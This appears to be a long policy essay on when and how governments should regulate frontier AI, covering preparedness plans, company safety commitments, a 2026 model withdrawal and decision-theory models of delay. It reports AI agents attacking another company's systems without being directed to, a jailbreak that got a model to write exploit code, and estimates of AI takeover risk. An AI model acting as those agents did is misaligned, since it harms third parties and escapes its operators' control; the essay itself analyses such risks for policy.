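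Critics of regulation would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, this includes using AI to find security weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. For biological weapons, it includes checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so defenders can intervene at several points, and these defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

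There is some historical support for this. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders now use them routinely. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes were more disruptive. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could knock out major shopping sites and search engines, and government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. They also concede that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

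The year's incidents provide evidence for both sides. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described on the DealBook panel how his company had used AI to fight back against OpenAI's agents, which is an example of resilience. But the agents had already got in without anyone directing them to. This weakens the claim that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, but does not refute it, because OpenAI had not taken simple precautions. Resilience is also little help against a harm that leaves nobody able to recover.

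They also assume that AI will not suddenly take over its own development. An August 2026 essay in their guide reports, based on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The sample is small, and companies have released stronger models since. If AI systems did begin to run that research, defenders might have much less time to adapt, and the comparison with earlier technologies would be less useful.

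The plan also depends heavily on government doing its ordinary job well. Resilience needs money from legislatures, cooperation between agencies, and help for thousands of hospitals and small offices that have no security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on this underwhelming, and say it has not acted even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing. They warn that policymakers who don't invest now may later have to impose more burdensome and less effective controls.

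## What planning first would involve

Supporters of the plan-first approach also fear that a government will put off investing and then have to improvise. Winter and Bullock set out the approach most fully in April 2026 and called it radical optionality. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it well if the need becomes clear.

### Why prepare instead of regulating

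The proposal rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with serious military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
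4. Governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which Winter and Bullock leave others to defend. They accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress levelled off. Governments would then mainly have wasted public money, which is a smaller mistake than imposing a badly aimed rule.

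Their case against leaving AI to the market depends on the third assumption. If oversight is coming anyway, the remaining choice is whether officials prepare for it. An agency that starts learning during an emergency may well be too harsh, and may not make anyone safer. Companies therefore have their own reasons to want competent regulators.

Winter and Bullock also reject strict rules now, including those based on the precautionary principle. In its extreme form, the principle forbids anything risky until its developer proves it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. The European Union uses a milder form that weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting, and Winter and Bullock think this might be compatible with their approach. A third version holds that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, outweighs any finite benefit.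 Winter and Bullock reply that restraint in democracies might not lower the chance of catastrophe if authoritarian states kept developing AI, and that the benefits might also be infinite, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

The second reply shows that an appeal to infinity can't settle the question by itself. But Winter and Bullock then rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that caused it.

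Advocates of planning first also argue that people who want stricter rules should support these measures, because a treaty banning frontier development or a halt to building data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is still true of those two proposals, but less so of strict rules in general, now that three bills before Congress would let the government block a model.

The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments devote "an almost unlimited amount of money" to preparation, and they think a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could still be justified "a thousand times over". A measure with a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would have given CAISI $100 million a year. With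 a 5% chance of success, a year's spending on that scale would break even if success were worth $2 billion. To be worth it a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $2 trillion, roughly a fifteenth of annual US output. That isn't absurd for a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. But the calculation works only for measures that can't backfire, so the choice of measures matters a great deal.

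### The measures and what they cost developers

The first measures are reporting and transparency duties. A reporting duty makes a company send information to a government office, which can keep trade secrets and dangerous details confidential. A transparency duty makes a company publish information so that academics and other outsiders can examine it. Winter and Bullock want both, with the sensitive material going only to the government. Reporting can take very little work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalised, about five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department once every few months. Publication is a greater burden if it exposes trade secrets, so Winter and Bullock would limit it to what a company can reveal without helping its competitors.

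Duties that are easy to meet may also achieve very little. Bullock complains that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. An audit could show whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Audits take up staff time and give more people access to a company's secrets, though Winter and Bullock consider the burden fairly small. The auditor's incentives may be a bigger problem. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing as little trouble as possible. The federal draft would have let CAISI license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

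Whistleblower protection would stop companies from punishing employees who tell the government about serious risks. SB 53 protects only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks. Other California law covers all employees, but only if they report a violation of the law. Anthropic could probably have released its Mythos model in April without breaking any law, so an employee who warned officials about such a release might have had no protection. Winter and Bullock support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would cover warnings about substantial and specific dangers even when nobody has broken the law. Developers would face a few more frivolous lawsuits from former employees, and a badly drafted law might make it easier for staff to leave with trade secrets.

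Sharing information would place almost no burden on developers. Government could reassure companies that they may exchange certain safety findings without breaking competition law, and American and British testers could share their results with each other. Agencies also need secure channels between themselves, which they can't set up in the middle of an emergency.

The next measure is to let an agency define which models or companies a law covers, which would avoid poorly specified rules like SB 1047's fixed $100 million threshold. But small companies then couldn't be sure of staying exempt, and drafters probably added the threshold to reassure start-ups. Flexibility also takes decisions away from elected lawmakers, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress can delegate. Winter and Bullock would keep the agency's discretion narrow and have elected officials oversee its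 use.

For testing, supporters of planning first would make CAISI permanent, widen its role and subsidise independent evaluators. Developers would have to provide access and staff. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. A large company can provide these resources more easily than a small one.

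The last measure that affects developers directly is protecting model weights from theft. A government loses the option of delaying a model's release once a foreign intelligence service has a copy. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, which agencies could make a condition of federal grants and contracts. Their general claim that the burdens would be negligible is least convincing here, because a company that wanted those contracts would have to pay for the security, and defending against a foreign state is expensive.

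Taxpayers would bear most of the other costs. Winter and Bullock think even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, should get much more. Governments also struggle to hire experts who can earn far more at AI companies. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

### The parts of a working plan

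A government could adopt all these measures and still not know what to do when a company reported something alarming. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments as one kind of flexible rule but don't write one out. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that researchers have developed many ways to find dangerous abilities but far fewer to make sure somebody acts on the findings. Mehta adapts banking rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to models that companies use internally.

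A working plan needs a trigger that an inspector can observe. Mehta proposes a score that reflects how a company uses a model as well as how powerful it is:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computation used in training, adjusted for efficiency. *A* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independently the model can act, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many people and other systems the model can affect. If *C* is 10²⁷ operations, *A* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.1, the score is 8 × 10²⁵. If the company then connects the model to much more of its network and *R* rises to 0.5, the score rises to 4 × 10²⁶, although the model hasn't changed.

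Because the score is the product of three numbers, a fully isolated model scores almost zero however capable it is. But OpenAI thought its agents were isolated before the July attack on Hugging Face. Mehta therefore sets a minimum *R* for highly capable models. The plan would also tighten controls immediately if a model crossed a stated capability threshold, even if its score had not yet risen.

Somebody then has to confirm that the danger is real. In Mehta's scheme, a government coordinator sorts reports by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone has confirmed it, and whether similar problems are appearing at other companies. The coordinator passes each report to a standing group that handles that kind of danger. The group must be independent of the company concerned. Mehta would also weight earlier testing by how much access the testers had to the model. As a first guess, an hour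 with full access to the model's weights would count as a full hour, and an hour through the public interface as 12 minutes.

Officials also need legal authority. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau can demand reports of AI incidents, so Mehta's scheme would start as a voluntary trial. The plan should then specify an action and a deadline. The standing groups would have instructions ready for steps such as disconnecting a model from the network or revoking access to it, and would take the most extreme cases to the National Security Council.

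Planners can easily forget to set a condition for lifting the measure. Without one, the company doesn't know what it has to fix, and officials have little reason to end the measure. Finally, everyone involved needs to rehearse, so that they find problems such as an unanswered phone number before an emergency.

### An example: AI that automates AI research

The plan below shows how these parts could fit together. It is an illustration, not anyone's proposal, and officials would have to replace its numbers after trying them out.

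| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system completes, without human help, at least 20 of 40 unpublished research projects that would each take an experienced AI researcher about a month. Companies run this test every quarter. |
| Confirmation | Within 10 days, CAISI repeats the test with 40 new projects and full access to the system. If the company refuses access, CAISI treats the result as confirmed. |
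| Legal power | A law passed in advance lets the commerce secretary restrict the use of a named model for AI research, and nothing else. The company can get a court hearing within 14 days of the restriction. |
| Action and deadline | Within 72 hours of confirmation, the company stops the model from starting training runs or altering its successor without a person's approval. Customers keep their access, and safety research continues under supervision. |
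| Condition for lifting | Evaluators plant 100 acts of sabotage in the model's work and the company catches at least 95. A hired team also tries for two weeks to steal the weights and fails. The order expires after 90 days unless a court renews it. |
| Rehearsal | Twice a year, CAISI sends the company a fake test result without warning. The company must cut the model off from its research computers within 12 hours. |

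Suppose a company's model reaches the trigger on February 1. CAISI confirms the result by February 11, the restriction starts by February 14, and a judge hears any challenge by February 28. The restriction expires on May 15 unless a court renews it. Before the trigger, the company's obligations are four tests and two drills a year. Afterwards, it may be unable to use its best model freely for three months. Amodei's proposed waiting period, by contrast, would apply after every significant advance, whether or not the model could do research by itself.

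The test would sometimes give the wrong answer by chance. If each project is an independent trial, a system that can complete 45% of such projects will still complete 20 or more out of 40 about 30% of the time. Requiring the system to reach 20 again in a second test cuts these false alarms to about 10%. But a system that can complete 55% would then be missed about 40% of the time, instead of about 20% with a single test. Using more projects would reduce both errors, and testing again each quarter would give officials another chance to identify a system they had missed.

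The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. Whether a system completes 19 projects or 20 doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. But picking a number early lets people argue about it before they know which company it will hurt.

### Larger plans

A plan for one capability doesn't settle what the United States should do about the race as a whole. Some AI safety researchers sort the possibilities into Plans A to D by how hard governments and companies are trying to avoid disaster. The descriptions in this table come from Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, and the time estimates come from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025).

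| Plan | Who acts | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement that each can verify | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that takes alignment seriously | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Companies race, and a few worried employees do what they can | Very little |

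Greenblatt's tentative personal estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. A world able to reach Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways too, so the agreement itself wouldn't account for the whole difference.

The AI Futures Project published a detailed Plan A in July 2026. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post by someone who contributed to the writing, the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. The two countries would control new chips, locate existing ones and audit each other's data centres. The pause could continue if researchers still hadn't solved alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the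 AI Futures Project.

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own authors individually give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Together, those figures imply only about a 2 to 8% chance that the agreement happens and lasts. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

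This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but some of the groundwork would be useful anyway. Marsh suggests that Congress create a small joint committee on advanced AI for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. Marsh also suggests that the government build a register of where AI chips are and who owns them. American intelligence agencies could start on this without China's help, because large data centres run hot and are hard to hide.

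Marsh also suggests equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without it, officials could stop training only by unplugging the chips, so companies would lose most of their income and fight any agreement. The government could test the equipment in small data centres first, then plan how to install it widely if a deal were reached. Installing it widely would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors, so the government would be late if it started preparing only after a deal.

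Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work who later joined Anthropic, prefers to talk about a playbook rather than a plan. To Karnofsky, "plan" suggests that disaster is the default and that several difficult things must all go right to avoid it. A playbook is a set of efforts that each help somewhat even if the others fail. Karnofsky's playbook consists of alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies and better security. This is a good way to decide what to fund, and it depends far less than Plan A on any single breakthrough. It is less useful to an official on the day a company reports that its model can do AI research, because it contains no assigned tasks or deadlines.

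### How companies' own commitments fared

AI companies have had if-then commitments of their own since 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, required stronger safeguards as models reached higher levels of ability. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

The commitments did have some effect in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protection because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it had no definite proof that the product was dangerous. Both companies added safeguards before they were certain of the danger, as a cautious plan would require.

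The companies also relaxed their rules as their models approached the thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework letting it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders.

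In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other companies didn't. The third version of its policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts several of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others raced ahead, the world could be less safe.

Companies can have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they understood the danger, as Amodei found with Anthropic's early policy. But the same company wrote the rule, judged whether it had complied and decided when to change it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company relaxed a safeguard because it was unnecessary or inconvenient.

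SB 53 constrains large developers a little by requiring them to follow their published frameworks. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. To make these commitments hold, a legislature could delay any weakening by, say, 90 days, so that a company couldn't relax a safeguard the week before releasing a model that needed it.

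### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, it was the US government's turn to act on a dangerous capability. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

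Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the government hadn't ordered it to cut off Americans. Commerce let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, so the public lost access for a little under 19 days.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some of its own, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. This account comes from the company under investigation, and the government has published no evidence that contradicts it. Bullock leaves open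 whether the decision was wise.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department often uses such letters privately to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

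Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress in June, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

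Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the controls "novel and uncertain". Someone using Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers, a method called distillation. But export rules distinguish between source code, which people can read, and the version of a program that a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version a computer runs doesn't count as an export, even though experts can sometimes reverse-engineer it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

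The government lacked nearly every part of a working plan. It had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before officials act. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The condition for lifting the order was vague. Officials told Anthropic that they would remove the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

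The improvised order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, within 18 days. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the model had to be withdrawn.

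The disruption reached other companies. On June 26, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable. Bullock sees the events of June as evidence for preparing, because officials seemed surprised and had to rely on powers that Congress wrote without anything like frontier AI in mind.

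### Objections to planning first

Amodei thinks preparation alone is no longer enough. In the June 2026 essay that proposed binding tests, he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had supported measures that "preserve optionality" because nothing stronger had seemed possible, but that the risks were now "clearly here". He still thought some measures were premature, and said lawmakers should instead lay the foundations for a faster response. By November, he thought several of those measures were no longer premature.

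Winter and Bullock think governments need years to build capacity, but in July Bullock wrote that AI might have extremely serious national security implications within two years. If both claims are right, a government that follows radical optionality and only prepares now may not be ready in time. It would do better to start preparing now while adopting a few simple rules that it can enforce with its existing staff. Amodei's approach depends on the same preparation, since a power to block dangerous models is worth little without people who can test them. The two camps disagree over whether to create that power now or later.

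Another objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are mostly for gathering information and hiring people, and that such measures are hard to abuse. They left out broader emergency powers because of the danger of abuse, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. They would also require any AI system that officials use to refuse illegal orders.

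Their reply works for the measures they list, but it doesn't fully apply to a plan like the one above, which includes a power to restrict a model. Without that power, officials may improvise again as they did in June, but including it requires supporters of planning to trust whoever is in office. Officials issued the June order without any such law, which is evidence for including the power with strict limits.

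A narrow new power wouldn't necessarily replace the broad existing one. An administration that disliked the court hearing or the 90-day limit could send another export control letter instead. To prevent this, Congress would have to state that export law doesn't cover ordinary use of a model. The remote access bill that Congress was considering in June would do the opposite.

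## Acting before the evidence is in

People in technology policy have long debated whether government should take a power now or wait until the need is clear. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why neither answer works well. While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the best-known summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In 1908, for example, governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

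Both camps can cite the Collingridge dilemma. The regulation camp expects frontier AI to become harder to control as more businesses rely on it and the methods for building it spread. Sceptics answer that nobody yet knows enough to decide what a rule should cover.

Much of Collingridge's work is about escaping the dilemma, and Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of that work. Collingridge advised making choices that people can correct later, by keeping several options available, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and stopping any one technology from becoming entrenched. For frontier AI, this might mean that a hospital keeps a way of working without its AI supplier, so that a regulator can suspend a model without closing the hospital. The US government forced Fable 5 out of use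 in June 2026, when the model had been public for three days, and the order would have done far more damage if the model had been public for years.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it real but less disabling than it sounds. Regulators have often controlled pollution from new products because even a new kind of engine emits familiar substances. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to understand but easier to control, because competent organisations run a limited number of facilities and engineers build in several layers of protection before anything goes wrong. The United States has had one large failure at a commercial reactor, in 1979, and its projected death toll is zero. Nuclear regulation shows that precautions can work before anyone knows how likely an accident is, though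 sceptics may be right that it cost too much.

Frontier AI shares some of these advantages, since a handful of companies build it in large data centres, but it is much less well understood. The article counts newly identified causes of harm, and technologies with broad and poorly defined abilities, among the hardest risks to manage. It also warns that letting regulation lag and then catch up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, and the two camps disagree about whether that is true of AI.

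### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for acting while knowledge is poor, but people use the name for rules that require very different things.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. It says that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It leaves open how much they should do. Applied to frontier AI, the principle would easily support a duty to report incidents, but supporters of a pause would still have to show that a pause was cost-effective.

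In 1998 a group of scientists and environmental campaigners went further with the Wingspread Statement, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. On the strictest reading, the proposer must prove the activity safe before it can go ahead, which is the version Winter and Bullock rejected. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement also makes the developer make its case first, but how strict it is would depend on what the developer had to show. A company can show that a model passed certain tests, but not that it will never contribute to a catastrophe.

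The European Commission set out the EU's milder version of the precautionary principle in 2000. Under it, officials should weigh the costs of acting against those of doing nothing, keep precautions in proportion to the risk, treat similar risks alike, and review each measure as the science improves. They can still impose a strict measure immediately if the comparison of costs favours one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strict version of the precautionary principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks too, as the example of nuclear power and coal smoke suggests, and a ban on frontier AI might delay medical cures or move development to a less careful country. Nobody can prove that the ban is safe, so a principle that forbids anything not proven safe also forbids the ban. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on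 the risks of the new technology and barely notice those of the rule.

A defender could reply that the principle applies only to new activities, and that a ban leaves things as they are. But the defender would then need a separate reason to care more about people AI might kill than about people who die of diseases AI might have cured. The objection seems decisive against the strict version. It does not defeat the Rio and EU versions, because both already take the downsides of acting into account.

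Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, government should give it special attention, but still look for the cheapest effective precaution and check that it doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own. He also thinks it is worth paying something to avoid irreversible harm, because this keeps future choices open. For frontier AI, this reasoning favours inspections and better security over an indefinite ban, unless the cheaper measures clearly fail.

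### Unlimited losses and unlimited benefits

Some people think no finite benefit can justify any chance of an infinite loss. Winter and Bullock replied that the benefits might be infinite too, in which case subtracting the loss from the benefits gives no answer.

Policymakers can still choose between policies. Let *V* be the value of a long and good future, and *s* the probability of reaching it. A policy is worth *s* × *V* plus some finite gains and losses. As *V* grows, the finite part stops mattering, and the best policy is the one with the highest *s*. Getting the benefits a few years late is then a tiny loss compared with losing them for good, whether through AI or in some other way.

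Suppose, for illustration, that wars, pandemics and other dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that advanced AI would remove that danger. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the delay also had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban, it would have to lower the risk by about 1.1 points. The reply about unlimited benefits is therefore a strong argument against measures that might lose those benefits forever, but a weak one against a short pause that does end.

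Infinite stakes also make the calculation useless in practice. A change in *s* of a millionth of a percentage point would outweigh millions of deaths from delay, and nobody can estimate changes that small. Very large but finite stakes are more useful, because ordinary losses still affect the result.

### A small model of waiting

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Frontier AI is dangerous with probability *p*, and if it is dangerous and unregulated, it causes a loss *L*. A rule costs *C* and prevents a share *a* of the loss. Government can impose the rule now or wait until it learns whether the danger is real. If it waits and the danger is real, the rule comes too late with probability *q*, in which case government still pays *C* but prevents none of the loss.

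The expected cost of acting now is

*C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L*

and the expected cost of waiting is

*p*[*C* + (1 − *a*)*L* + *qaL*].

Let *p* = 0.05, *L* = 1,000, *C* = 10 and *a* = 0.5.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + 0.05 × 500 | 35 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of being late | 0.05 × (10 + 500 + 250) | 38 |
| Wait, with a 30% chance of being late | 0.05 × (10 + 500 + 150) | 33 |
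| Spend 1 on planning, which cuts the chance of being late to 20% and raises *a* to 0.6 | 1 + 0.05 × (10 + 400 + 120) | 27.5 |
| Spend 1 on planning that changes nothing, with a 50% chance of being late | 1 + 38 | 39 |

Waiting saves the cost of the rule in the 95% of cases where the danger isn't real, an average saving of 9.5. This is its option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. Against that, waiting loses 25*q* on average by being late. Waiting is therefore better whenever *q* is below 9.5 ÷ 25, or 38%. In general, the break-even point is

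*q* = (1 − *p*)*C* ÷ (*paL*).

If the loss were ten times larger, waiting would be better only if government's chance of being late were below 3.8%, which is Grace's asymmetry argument in another form. If the probability of danger were 1% instead of 5%, waiting would be better even if government were certain to be late, because the rule would cost 10 and prevent an average loss of only 5.

Planning produces the lowest cost in the table, but only if it works. A plan that made government faster without improving the rule would bring the total to 31.5. A plan that improved the rule but left the chance of being late at 50% would bring it to 36.5, which is worse than acting now. In this example, spending on legal authority and rehearsals lowers the total more than spending on better drafting.

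The model leaves out much, and small corrections can change which policy is better. For instance, it assumes that a rule written today works as well as one written later. Sceptics would say that today's rule would work less well because it would be written with less knowledge. If acting now prevented only 40% of the loss, it would cost 40, and waiting would be better even with a 50% chance of being late.

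The model also assumes that a government that waits never regulates by mistake. If it reacted to false alarms in a fifth of the cases without real danger, waiting would cost another 1.9, erasing nearly all its advantage in the 30% case. It also assumes that the government never repeals an unnecessary rule. If officials could repeal one after paying half its cost, acting now would cost only 30.25. A rule that expires or is easy to withdraw therefore has option value of its own.

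Some rules might raise the danger, as Patel fears an immediate pause would, which would make *a* negative. Companies may also behave differently once they know that government is waiting. The larger omission is how government learns the truth, which here happens at some point without any effort to find out. Economists who have built fuller models disagree about when to act largely because they make different assumptions about where that knowledge comes from.

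### Learning by waiting, learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

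Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. The disaster would cost an industry between one and five times its output, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% to about 8%. The new technology should take about 40 years to spread to every industry if it grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

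The result also applies when the benefits become almost infinite, as they do when the technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future. The best level of adoption then falls to zero, because a short delay hardly reduces such benefits, while a disaster could ruin everything. This holds only if the damage would be larger than what the technology produces; if it would be smaller, faster growth favours more adoption.

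The argument depends on people learning at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying people can recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread. Joshua Gans (2024) studied what happens when people learn about harms from adoption. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) says that kind of learning generally favours faster adoption. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning and recommends a limit that changes with what people have learned so far.

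The incidents of 2026 fit both assumptions. People learned a great deal about AI agents from the July attack on Hugging Face, and most of it came from an unreleased model. But it took outsiders at Amazon to find the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

A more serious limit is that Acemoglu and Lensman study adoption by industries and say little about development inside AI companies. They advise keeping the technology out of the most harmful uses until the risk looks low, which resembles the EU's rules for high-risk uses. Such a policy wouldn't have prevented the July attack.

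### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience, is much less willing to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether to have risky surgery. Waiting is dangerous too, because a superintelligence that shared human goals might prevent most ordinary deaths.

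Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. This threshold assumes that the only alternative is never launching. If waiting is also an option, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's model is much lower.

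Suppose that safety research lowers the risk at a steady yearly rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate, 1 in 40 a year, and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Bostrom's formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Beyond that point, waiting another year costs more life through ordinary deaths than it saves by making AI safer.

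The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20%. The last column uses a different moral assumption, that the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a good future. It replaces individual deaths with the invented 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait, counting only people now alive | Best wait, counting only humanity's survival |
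|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

The delays that the two moral views recommend differ by only a few years if safety research is fast, but by decades if it is slow. For people now alive, slow progress is a reason to give up waiting, because many of them would die before it made much difference. Someone concerned with the whole future would usually wait longer if progress were slow, though the best delay is still finite because other dangers continue in the meantime.

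Damon Binder made an earlier version of this comparison in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people, who weigh the risk against their own deaths, should accept even more risk. This is a reason not to leave the launch date to a few company leaders, particularly old or ill ones.

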